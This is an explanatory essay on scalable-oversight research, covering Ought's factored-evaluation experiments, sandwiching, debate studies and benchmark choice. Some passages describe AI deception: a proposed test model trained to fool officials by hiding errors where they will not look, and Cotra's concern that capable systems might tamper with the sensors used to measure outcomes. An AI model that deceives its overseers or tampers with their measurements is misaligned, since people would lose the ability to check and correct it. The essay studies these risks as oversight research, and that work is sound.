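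Other settings gave worse results from the same judgements. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, accuracy was 0.67 and precision was 0.90. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which seems a natural choice for someone who hasn't seen the data, accuracy fell to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55 and recall only 0.25.

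The natural-looking setting accepted half of the true claims but about a third of the false ones. (Ought's list of individual trees contains nine false acceptances, while its summary figures imply eight.) With only 49 trees, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 0.69 is therefore probably too high as a forecast for new reviews. Ought could have chosen the settings on half of the trees and tested them on the other half, but that would have left only about 25 trees for the test.

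The judges still showed some sign of noticing bad arguments. Using the 25th percentile, Ought found that 9 of the 25 trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with 1 of the 24 trees for true claims. This comparison also came after the fact, but it fits the idea that judges can recognise a very weak step when there is one, though most of the trees for false claims had no step that scored so low.

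### How a false claim gets past the judges

In Ought's simplified version, one false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it by quoting the review, which described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as a movie about "slumming brats". The reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults in their twenties, but a judge who sees only these quotations will reasonably think of teenagers.

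The review contains several hints that the group is older, including that one member has graduated from college. But the hints are spread over a text that might be 5,000 characters long, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. In the general pattern Ought described, the false claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

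A short rebuttal can't close this gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first expert's quotations make the claim 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1, and the review contains five independent hints that each cut the odds in half. Someone who reads the whole review gets odds of 3 to 32, or about 9%, and rejects the claim. A judge who sees a rebuttal with room for only one hint gets odds of 3 to 2, or 60%, and accepts it. The second expert isn't at fault, because no single hint would have been enough to change the judge's decision.

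In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The four subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they sound convincing, but they don't show that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who was actually pleased by the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert understood the flaw but couldn't point it out, because the review contains no sentence about evidence missing from someone else's argument. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances.

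Scattered evidence also makes it hard to defend true claims. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations can't convey this. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 cases in which the group rejected a true claim. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8, but these mistakes reflect the quality of the arguments more than decomposition itself.

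Ought's main proposed remedy was to let the second expert make claims too. That expert could then respond that the activists are adults and support the claim with quotations for other judges to check. In the invented example, the judge would get all five hints in a single sentence. This should work when somebody can state the missing context as a claim, as in the activist and China cases. It's less clear that it would work for irony or tone, where two judges might interpret the same passage differently even after reading the whole review. Ought hadn't tested the remedy when it published.

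### Support, failure or neither?

Ought interprets the results as showing that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, even when the arguments have only a few steps. Evans announced the results in the same terms. The claim that it can distinguish some arguments is fair, but it is weaker support for decomposition than it seems. Judges at depths 1 and 2 had evidence and those at depth 0 had none, so some improvement was to be expected. Ought also had no group in which one person saw an entire depth-2 tree. Such a judge might have noticed that the subclaims didn't fit together, or might have been persuaded by them. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether splitting up the argument helped or hurt.

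Wei Dai's comment that the results were not very conclusive therefore seems right for the claim trees, and the relay's organisers said much the same about their own results. The album-review game provided even less evidence, because Ought published no results that anyone could compare with chance.

Some critics have gone further and argued that the relay failed just as one would expect, because every company already shows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. The parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresees. An engineer may find that the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, but only if she understands both. On this view, a few small experiments can't outweigh so much everyday experience.

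The usual reply to the critics is that companies have troubles that a tree of workers wouldn't have. Employees compete for credit and have different interests, and their time is expensive. In HCH, every worker is a copy of the same person, and there are as many copies as anyone needs. The relay partly supports the critics, because its players all wanted to solve the puzzle and still got lost in long notes and hidden bugs. But most of them were strangers with little practice, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. They were also producing answers rather than evaluating them. An opponent may need to find only one error to expose a faulty answer, so the relay's failure is weak evidence about evaluation. The activist claim is better evidence for the critics, because the second expert knew the truth and still had no short way to show it.

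Ought's data isn't enough to settle this disagreement, and the follow-up experiments don't seem to have appeared. *Ought*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts about the organisation, lists a post on automating reasoning about the future for November 2020 and one on a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3 for December. None of the later titles refers to a repeat of the claim-tree experiment with the settings fixed in advance.

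## Why were experiments with people slow and costly?

In the album-review game, a single root question could take a group months. Ought describes an extreme case from 2019 in which judges asked 42 subquestions and 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. After more than two months, there was still no verdict on the root question.

The rules made this kind of growth likely. Each of a judge's six questions went to another judge, who could ask six more. If every judge asks all six, there are 42 subquestions after two levels, and a third level adds 216 more.

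Much of the two months was probably spent waiting, since even at half an hour each, 195 assignments come to less than 100 hours of work. The game was turn-based so that people could take part at any time of day, and a judge who wanted to build on the answer to her first question had to wait for other people to answer it.

### Following a single branch

Ought responded with a version of the game called *Most Interesting Branch*. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore just one path down the tree, and each yields to the other's answer everywhere else. If every judge still asks six questions but only one goes to another judge, three levels contain 18 subquestions instead of 258.

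This saving makes the verdict depend on the experts choosing the right branch. In the flood example, an honest expert who missed the foundations clause in chapter 9 might agree to explore the branch about costs, where the summary is accurate. The judges would then never reach the omission. With the full tree, one of them might have found it by asking about conditions, as the official did.

A wrong answer may also rest on several small exaggerations in different branches, none serious enough on its own to show that the answer is wrong. A single path can expose only one of these. Researchers also learn less from each game, since they see only how the few judges along that path performed. Following a single path was probably still worthwhile, because Ought needed to finish trees before it could tell whether a strategy reliably led to the right answer.

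### Several people for every step

Ensembling multiplied the work again, because it required several judgements of each step. In the film-review experiment, Ought (2020) collected 1,552 judgements for the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, or about 7.5 per step. It had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought took this as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough, and suggested it might be worth starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

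Deeper trees quickly require many more judgements, at 7.5 per step. The average depth-2 tree had one step for the root claim and about 3.2 for the subclaims. If each subclaim had 3.2 subclaims of its own, and so on down, a depth-5 tree of the kind Ought hoped to use would have about 152 steps and need about 1,140 judgements.

Ensembling takes even more work in the album-review game, because judges there write their own questions. Three judges in the same position may ask three different sets of questions, and each set needs its own subtree. With three judges for every question, there could be 3 times as many subquestions at the first level, 9 times as many at the second and 27 times as many at the third.

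The answer key also required more people, because one expert per root claim was too few. When Ought reviewed the mistakes, it found that the root claim was not necessarily false in 3 of the 9 false acceptances. In 5 of the 12 cases where the group rejected a true claim, the claim's truth was ambiguous. Ought recommended that several people review a root claim before anyone builds a tree on it.

Ought also had a small pool of participants, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Someone who remembers an earlier step is no longer judging with limited context. Ought avoided repeat assignments where it could, asked participants whether they had seen too much, and threw out the judgements of those who had.

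### Changing the experiment

Ought spent a lot of effort working out which experiment to run. When good strategies didn't emerge from play, its own staff took over devising them. They planned to test each strategy on single-layer trees before trying larger ones.

Stuhlmüller wrote that the experiments changed a lot from week to week because they were meant to get feedback on the set-up, not to gather data. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining the set-up at any point and scale up instead. This is a good defence of the slow pace, but the changes also meant that results from many hours of play could not be pooled.

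Changing the rules of an experiment could also mean changing the software. Ought had built its web app, Mosaic, around factored generation, so it was poorly suited to the work once participants began evaluating answers. In 2019, Ought was developing a replacement, Mosaic2, to let researchers set up factored generation, factored evaluation or debate without writing a separate app for each. Contractors were also working on algorithms to match participants with the next piece of work.

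Ought looked for contractors who could work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because participants needed time to become skilled at the game. Some of that skill presumably stopped being useful whenever the rules changed.

### What did it cost?

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. Ought had advertised the work at $25 an hour, so 150 hours cost $3,750 a week, or about $195,000 a year. Ought was spending around $1 million a year when it placed the advertisement, so participants' pay was probably a fairly small part of its costs. Finding people wasn't the main obstacle either. Stuhlmüller reported more applications than Ought could manage, and Ought temporarily took the advertisement down.

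Ought's grants are a poor guide to what the experiments cost. In May 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 to help Ought hire and support up to four more employees by 2020, likely including a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. It recommended $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a further $1,593,333 in January 2020.

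All three grants were for general support, so Ought could spend the money as it thought best. The last two made up 83% of the total of about $3.1 million and arrived just as the experiments with people were ending.

### How many trees would have been enough?

Ought's judges were right about 65% of the time at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. To find out whether a difference this small is real, researchers can work out the sample they need in advance. For two separate sets of trees, a standard approximation is:

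n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trees at each depth, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, called its *power*. With accuracies of 0.65 and 0.69, n is about 2,160, whereas Ought had 49.

Each depth-1 tree received about 7 judgements and each depth-2 tree about 32, so 2,160 trees of each depth would take roughly 84,000 judgements. That is 44 times as many as Ought collected at those two depths. If each judgement took five minutes, the judges would need 7,000 hours. This is about 47 weeks of work for Ought's whole pool, and it would cost $175,000 at $25 an hour. Experts would also have to build all 4,320 trees before the judging could start.

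A paired design would need far fewer judgements. Ought had its judges assess the same claims at both depths, so it could compare the two verdicts on each claim. A paired test uses only the claims on which the verdicts differ, because the others don't help to show which depth is better. If the verdicts differ on 10% of claims, a four-point advantage for depth 2 means that depth 2 alone is right on 7% of claims and depth 1 alone on 3%. The test then needs about 490 claims and 19,000 judgements. If the verdicts differ on 20% of claims, it needs about 980 claims and 38,000 judgements. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 44% of claims, and pairing would save no judgements.

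Detecting a bigger difference takes even fewer trees. An unpaired test needs only about 325 trees at each depth to distinguish 65% from 75%. With 49, it could reliably detect only a rise from 65% to about 88% or higher. Ought's experiment was therefore very unlikely to settle whether depth helps unless the benefit was very large. Ought suggested that depths 1 and 2 might be too close together and that a future experiment might need a larger depth. That could well produce a clearer difference, but each tree would need many more judgements.

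These estimates are also somewhat optimistic because they treat the trees as independent. In fact, the same people judged many of them, so one unusually trusting participant can affect many verdicts.

### What has become cheaper?

Researchers can now recruit judges through online panels and have a language model play the experts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people recruited through Prolific. Participants had to speak English as their first language and have a 95% approval rate on the platform. Each judged only one debate, which avoids the contamination problem Ought had.

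The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate. In the album-review game, people had to write two expert answers to each subquestion, so using a model would remove much of the human work and waiting.

The participants only had to read three turns from each side, though, and the debaters were told to keep each turn within 100 words. Ought's film-review experiment would suit this kind of panel well, because a judge there read only a few hundred characters. If each person judged 50 steps from 50 different trees, about 1,700 people could supply all 84,000 judgements. But a panel of untrained people who each take part once can't replace the judges in the album-review game, who had to invent good questions and get better at it over months.

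Even 507 decisions give imprecise estimates once researchers divide them among several conditions. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect across their five conditions. When they compared accuracy in two versions of debate, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −15 to +13 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a four-point advantage like the one between Ought's two depths.

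Model judges are cheaper still. The same study includes more than 75,000 decisions by language models, nearly as many as the 84,000 in the calculation above. But debate helped the human judges more consistently than it helped the models, so many model decisions can't simply replace a smaller number of human ones.

### Why did Ought move to language models?

Ought later wrote that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool. The change may have been more gradual than this suggests, since in February 2020 Ought (2020) still described its work as small in scale and "mostly with human experts".

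In 2019, Ought already expected to automate its participants' work over time. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. That December, the LessWrong post *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited people to try a version of Elicit built on it.

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) states that "human work is too expensive" when discussing how to make good reasoning available to everyone, including people who could never afford a trained forecaster. This explains why Ought wanted to automate reasoning, but not why it stopped running experiments with people.

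Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as the natural continuation of the earlier research, now that language models could do the work. For example, Elicit would answer a scientific question by finding relevant papers, answering the question from each abstract and combining the answers. He also said that working on a practical application had helped bring research assumptions closer to the conditions of real use.

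Ought gave a fuller explanation in August 2022, in reply to a forum user's question about its approach. In the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether it should have simplified the task or whether the method didn't work. Its findings seemed unlikely to hold up in practical use. Building a product gave Ought a clearer idea of which tasks mattered.

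These reasons don't include the cost of participants. They come from a reply, more than two years after the experiments ended, to a question about why Ought was building a product. Ought doesn't seem to have published a specific reason for stopping when it did. The brittle results and the prospect of better models probably both contributed, but this is an inference.

The move had drawbacks, some of which Ought acknowledged. In 2022, it considered language models barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from them. It also sometimes learned nothing new about alignment from the features users wanted most. By then, about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month, and they could rate its answers with a thumbs up or down. But nobody in Elicit plays the malicious expert, so its popularity is not evidence that a judge with limited context can resist one.

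## What does a sandwiching experiment test?

Ought had people play its experts because no language model could. By early 2021, GPT-3 seemed to have more knowledge of some subjects than many of its users, so a model could take over that role. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used medical advice as an example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3's training text covered far more illnesses and remedies than most people know about, but the model tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving its best advice. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could draw out that advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

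Cotra's proposal, sandwiching, puts a model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better. The less capable group has to get expert-quality work out of the model. For instance, software engineers first train a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and then people who can't code try to train one that performs as well. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help. Models could explain technical terms to them or justify answers in simpler language, and researchers could train them and filter out their mistakes. She also suggested splitting the problem among many people, as in HCH.

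This design lets researchers check the overseers' work against a known answer that the overseers can't use. In the flood example, city officials would work with the model to decide which summaries are right, and engineers would grade their verdicts only afterwards. Cotra agreed in discussion that the non-experts' training process should use no data from the experts. If it did, a good result might show only that experts can supervise the model.

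Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. In the outer loop, experts assess whether the non-experts were right, and researchers then improve the oversight technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop on a system that outperforms every expert.

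One early objection was that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. For example, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows both. One reply was that the owner could probably do as well after studying law for a year, and that a large team of people, each thinking briefly, might replace the year of study. The claim about the team is the factored cognition hypothesis, so a sandwiching experiment could test it if the non-experts split up the work.

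### The first demonstration

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues set out to show that sandwiching experiments were possible with existing models. They simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts.

One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story in full. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and could restart the conversation if they suspected it was sticking to a false claim. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

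| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. These gains are large for such a simple protocol, but the participants were overconfident in the answers that people would act on in real use. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

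The results leave out the best participant on each task. Working alone, these two scored 84% and 89%, better than the model, so they were not the non-experts the design requires. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Showing participants the correct answers also removed a central difficulty of oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to trust.

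It is also unclear what caused the gain. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that participants on MMLU were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result is also consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

A rough calculation shows how much people could gain by deferring to the model whenever they don't know an answer. Suppose a person either knows the answer or guesses among four options. To score 57.2% on MMLU without help, she must know about 43% of the answers. If she defers to the model on the rest, and it is right on 57.2% of them, her score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model may do worse on the questions that people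 don't know. Still, the MMLU result doesn't require any skill at catching the model's mistakes. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score, perhaps because participants could check the model's quotations against the story.

This habit helps less as models improve. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same person would beat the model by only about 4 points, compared with 18 in the MMLU calculation. *Confirmation bias* therefore argues that an oversight protocol should have to outperform simply deferring to the model.

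Some participants split up questions on their own. They asked for facts and definitions before the main question, or asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time. But each participant saw the whole question, and nobody compared this strategy with ordinary chat. The model often made mistakes, but these were not deliberate deception. The experiment therefore showed that researchers can run this kind of study with existing models, but it did not test factored cognition.

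### Hiding the text

Researchers can also make an ordinary reader a non-expert by hiding a text, as Ought did in its album-review game. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with each QuALITY story. Fourteen professional writers had read the stories and written short arguments for a right or a wrong answer, with up to three quotations. They earned a bonus of 50 cents whenever a judge accepted their argument for a wrong answer, and 10 cents for a right one.

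The 194 judges were online workers who chose between two answers. On the questions whose wrong answer looked most tempting, about half of them, the judges scored 68% when they saw only the story, 73% when they also saw the quotations for both answers, and 72% when they saw the arguments as well. Accuracy rose with the quotations but did not rise further with the arguments. About a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

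Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added a written counter-argument to each side and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 72.2% of the time when they had arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time when they had only the story and quotations. The difference was not significant.

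A year later, debate beat consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the full story, but they could question the debaters and ask for more rounds, with a small penalty to their score. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

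Judges began with almost no idea of the answer, so an unaided judge would have scored about 50%. The study estimated the highest realistic score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. Judges scored 84% with debate, which closed about 80% of the gap between those two figures.

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotations and a brief look at the story. The 2023 study tested whether two opposing experts are better than one who lies half the time, and it had no group that saw quotations without arguments. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters, though, and their sessions lasted longer, so debate's advantage can't come from the amount of quotation alone. It may come from letting the other side choose some of the quotations. In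 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later study, suggests that debate can also help when models write the arguments. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% in a naive baseline. But a debate judge normally reads the whole exchange, so these experiments don't show whether several workers who each see one part could reach the same verdict.

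### What a hidden text leaves out

Hiding a text from the judge simulates a lack of information. This handicap is easy to control, and it is realistic when a report is too long to read. But it leaves out cases where the judge has the right passage and doesn't understand it. Suppose the flood report gives the wall a safety factor of 1.3 against sliding, and the summary describes the wall as stable. The official can confirm the number but doesn't know whether 1.3 is enough. If she has never heard that walls can fail by sliding, she won't think to ask about it. Lacking a concept can therefore make her worse at splitting a question as well as at judging its parts.

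Researchers at New York University tried to test a real difference in skill. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes two pilots in which five judges with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten debates and ten consultancies for the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the same number for the second. The judges could search the web.

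The researchers dropped the project because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. Judges were right so often under consultancy that the test wasn't valid. The researchers explicitly did not treat this as a negative result for debate. That seems right, because an experiment can't show whether a protocol protects judges from misleading arguments if the arguments rarely mislead them in the first place.

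More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested language models as judges on code and logic. Debate improved on the baselines only when the judge was above a threshold of capability. If people have a similar threshold, success with hidden stories may be weak evidence about judges who lack the skill to assess even the smallest part.

### How to test decomposition in a sandwich

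A proper test of decomposition would use officials as the non-experts and engineers as the experts, and it would give the officials access to the full flood reports. It would compare at least five conditions:

- An official always accepts the model's verdict.
- One official chats freely with the model.
- Several officials chat with the model separately, then vote.
- Several officials each judge one part, and a fixed rule combines their answers.
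- One official works through the same parts but sees all of them.

The first two comparisons show whether the protocol beats deference and ordinary conversation. The last separates the benefit of asking good subquestions from the effect of limiting what each person sees. If the single official does better than the group, the subquestions may be useful, but limiting what each person sees has hurt the group's performance.

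The vote controls for effort, so it should take as much human time as the decomposition protocol. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, voting raised accuracy on QuALITY from 76.8% to 86.0% without requiring anyone to split up the questions. A decomposition protocol with four workers that scored 84% would look like a 7-point gain over one person chatting with the model, although the same four people could have done better by voting. All the groups also need equal access to the model, because a group that can ask it more questions has an advantage.

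The test needs a model that argues for wrong verdicts and has been trained or selected to fool officials. The model should know how the officials split the work, so that it can hide an error where they are least likely to notice it. Before the main experiment, researchers should confirm that the model regularly deceives officials who only chat with it. The officials should practise on a different kind of document and get no feedback on the test questions, a change that Bowman and colleagues planned for their follow-up work.

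If the split version then beats the vote on cases where the model is lying, the result would support decomposition in particular. The gain might just reflect extra labour if there were no vote to compare against, or the model's help if the model never lied.

### When models catch up with the experts

Sandwiching depends on experts who are better than the model. Researchers can still find such experts for some work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, studies users who can't fully specify the software they want or check the result, and has experts assess how close the model came to what the users intended. As models improve, though, fewer tasks will have such experts.

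Cotra anticipated the problem and suggested giving both groups the best available assistance. If a model picks stocks better than any analyst, researchers could train one copy with feedback from assisted analysts and another with feedback from assisted members of the public. Ideally, the two copies would behave alike, because a good method shouldn't depend on the expertise of the people using it. But the copies could also agree because both groups accept the same persuasive mistakes.

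Experts can share mistakes even without help from a model. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 specialists to predict the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page and measures which does better. Their individual predictions were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Yet their judgements were strongly correlated, at 0.54, which made the 15 specialists equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54)).

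The study reports this result as exploratory, and 50 tests are too few for a precise estimate. But if these specialists had served as the experts in a sandwiching experiment, a protocol that taught non-experts to match them would have looked successful even though its predictions were no better than a coin toss.

Researchers could use real outcomes instead, as this study did. Cotra proposed comparing a model trained on the judgements of assisted analysts with one trained on what stocks actually did over the following year. Experts then don't have to supply the correct answers, but the method only works for questions that later events settle. Cotra was also wary of relying on outcomes in the long run, because much more capable systems might tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure those outcomes.

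*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to keep using experts on questions too broad for any one of them. A specialist who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model's wrong answer then has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 30%.

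This indirect estimate is noisier, so in the example researchers would need almost four times as many questions as with a full answer key. The estimate would also be too high if specialists ruled out only the obviously bad options, because a capable model would avoid those too. Researchers could assign each specialist one option at random to assess, but then some specialists would have to judge options outside their field.

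## Which question-answering benchmarks can serve as a testbed?

Most experiments on oversight take their questions from existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers for scoring language models. This saves researchers from writing hundreds of questions themselves, but a benchmark that ranks models well may not suit an experiment with a judge and an expert. To test decomposition, it should have:

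- **Reliable answers.** If the answer key is wrong, a judge loses points for being right.
- **A gap between judge and expert.** Without one, the judge doesn't need the expert.
- **Room for improvement.** The expert must make some mistakes of its own for the judge to catch.
- **Several steps.** A question that turns on a single fact has no parts to hand out.
- **Plausible wrong answers.** A dishonest expert needs something to defend.
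- **Little leakage.** If the questions were in a model's training data, it may remember the answers instead of working them out.

### Why the requirements conflict

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which people and AI systems might correct each other's mistakes. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks against five criteria. The task had to resemble real oversight work, such as monitoring or auditing, and reflect current or near-future uses of AI. At least 90% of the labels had to be accurate, a screening model had to score below 70%, and the terms of use had to allow the research.

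The screening model was tested on 100 to 200 questions from each benchmark that looked suitable. The most common reason for excluding a benchmark was saturation, meaning that models already score near the maximum. For example, the screening model scored 95.8% on one test of finding backdoors in code. Other benchmarks were excluded because they relied on a language model's verdicts that no person had validated, or because they weren't available.

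The more accurate a model is, the more accurate a benchmark's labels need to be. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-answer questions and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A model whose true accuracy is 95% makes 45 mistakes on the 900 sound questions. It is also marked wrong on 95 of the faulty ones, where its correct answer doesn't match the key. So about two thirds of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. For a model whose true accuracy is 65%, the share is only 17%.

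Choosing tasks that are hard for models can also remove the gap between judge and expert. In the final suite of 3,957 questions, groups of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Similar accuracy suits a study of how people and models complement each other, but a decomposition experiment needs an expert clearly better than the judge.

Extra steps make the answer key less reliable. If 3% of single-step questions are faulty, about 11% of questions that chain four of them together will contain a fault, which breaks the 90% limit. Plausible wrong answers also make the key less reliable, because the easiest ones to defend may not be entirely wrong. Some of Ought's "false" claims about film reviews, for example, turned out to be arguable.

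Hard questions also take people longer to answer. Shi and colleagues withdrew a set of difficult reasoning puzzles that had passed their screening, partly because the puzzles were unrealistic and partly because their complexity caused long delays in collecting human answers. Publishing a benchmark lets others repeat an experiment, but it also makes the questions available to anyone collecting training data for the next model.

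### Questions with the steps built in

Multi-hop questions require facts from several places. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) started with 4,737 simple questions, each paired with a query to a large database of facts. A program made the queries more complex, for instance by adding a condition, and turned them into clumsy English. Online workers then rewrote the results in natural language. This produced Complex Web Questions, a set of 34,689 questions that cost about 11 cents each.

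One of them asks which city hosted the Euro 2012 football championship and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. A search for the author returns both Ken Follett, who was born in Cardiff, and Adam Zagajewski, who was born in Lviv. Only Lviv is on the list of host cities, so the last step resolves the uncertainty left by the first.

In 2018, splitting questions this way raised a model's score from 20.8% to 27.5%, while people with limited time reached 63.0%. Talmor and Berant acknowledged that the mix of questions was artificial because a program had chosen what to ask. Later researchers found another problem with multi-hop benchmarks: models could often answer without taking all the steps.

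Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent this. They took single-step questions about Wikipedia articles and joined two of them if the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. They then blanked out the name and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer the second question. The resulting set has about 25,000 questions with two to four steps. One asks for the year in which Napoleon occupied a certain city. It identifies the city only as the place where a woman's mother died, and the woman only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The subquestions are:

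1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
2. Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? Maria Theresa.
3. Where did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

According to *ConRAG* (2026), every MuSiQue question comes with its subquestions, their answers and a supporting paragraph for each step. The supporting paragraphs are mixed with distracting ones, for a total of 20. A judge who doesn't know the subject could check the answer to each subquestion against a single paragraph.

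The decomposition is therefore nearly given. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the published subquestions directly, with placeholders for earlier answers. The system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) has a language model write the subquestions but takes the number of steps from the question's identifier. Experiments like these can test whether a judge handles the parts well and combines them correctly, but not whether anyone would have found the right parts, which was often the difficulty in Ought's relay.

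The published answers to the subquestions are useful for planting errors, though. An expert could claim that Maria Theresa died in Berlin, which Napoleon occupied in 1806. That one known step would make the final answer wrong but still plausible, and researchers could see whether the judge rejects that step or a different one.

In synthetic tasks, a program generates the questions from rules. 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, includes questions based on 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. Researchers could apply such rules to invented families to generate new questions with 2, 4 or 8 steps, all about equally easy to judge. The correct answers would be certain and no model could have seen them, so these questions would test cleanly whether accuracy holds up in larger decomposition trees. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that the limited set of rules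 behind 2WikiMultihopQA makes it easy for large language models. Family trees also don't involve the disagreements about wording or importance that make a flood report hard to divide.

### Stories and exams

QuALITY's questions have no built-in steps. A college-educated adult who is fluent in English should be able to answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Researchers can make the questions harder by hiding the story or limiting the reading time. Bowman and colleagues cite a test in which people with strong incentives to be right couldn't answer reliably after 45 seconds with the text, which suggests that one or two keyword searches aren't enough.

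Some QuALITY questions are hard to split into subquestions. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues found the model less helpful with interpretive questions, such as what the story's message was. Suppose ten workers each read a tenth of a story about a farmer and his robot. Nine describe small acts of kindness, and the tenth reports that the farmer sells the robot. The message may depend on a hint in the second part that he needed the money, but the worker who read that part had no reason to mention the hint. The judge would already need some idea of the message to ask the right subquestion.

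MMLU's exam questions create a gap in knowledge instead. The 90% expert score used for comparison is an estimate of how a committee of specialists would do, not a measured result. Bowman and colleagues also note that similar multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so their model had to some extent been trained for the task.

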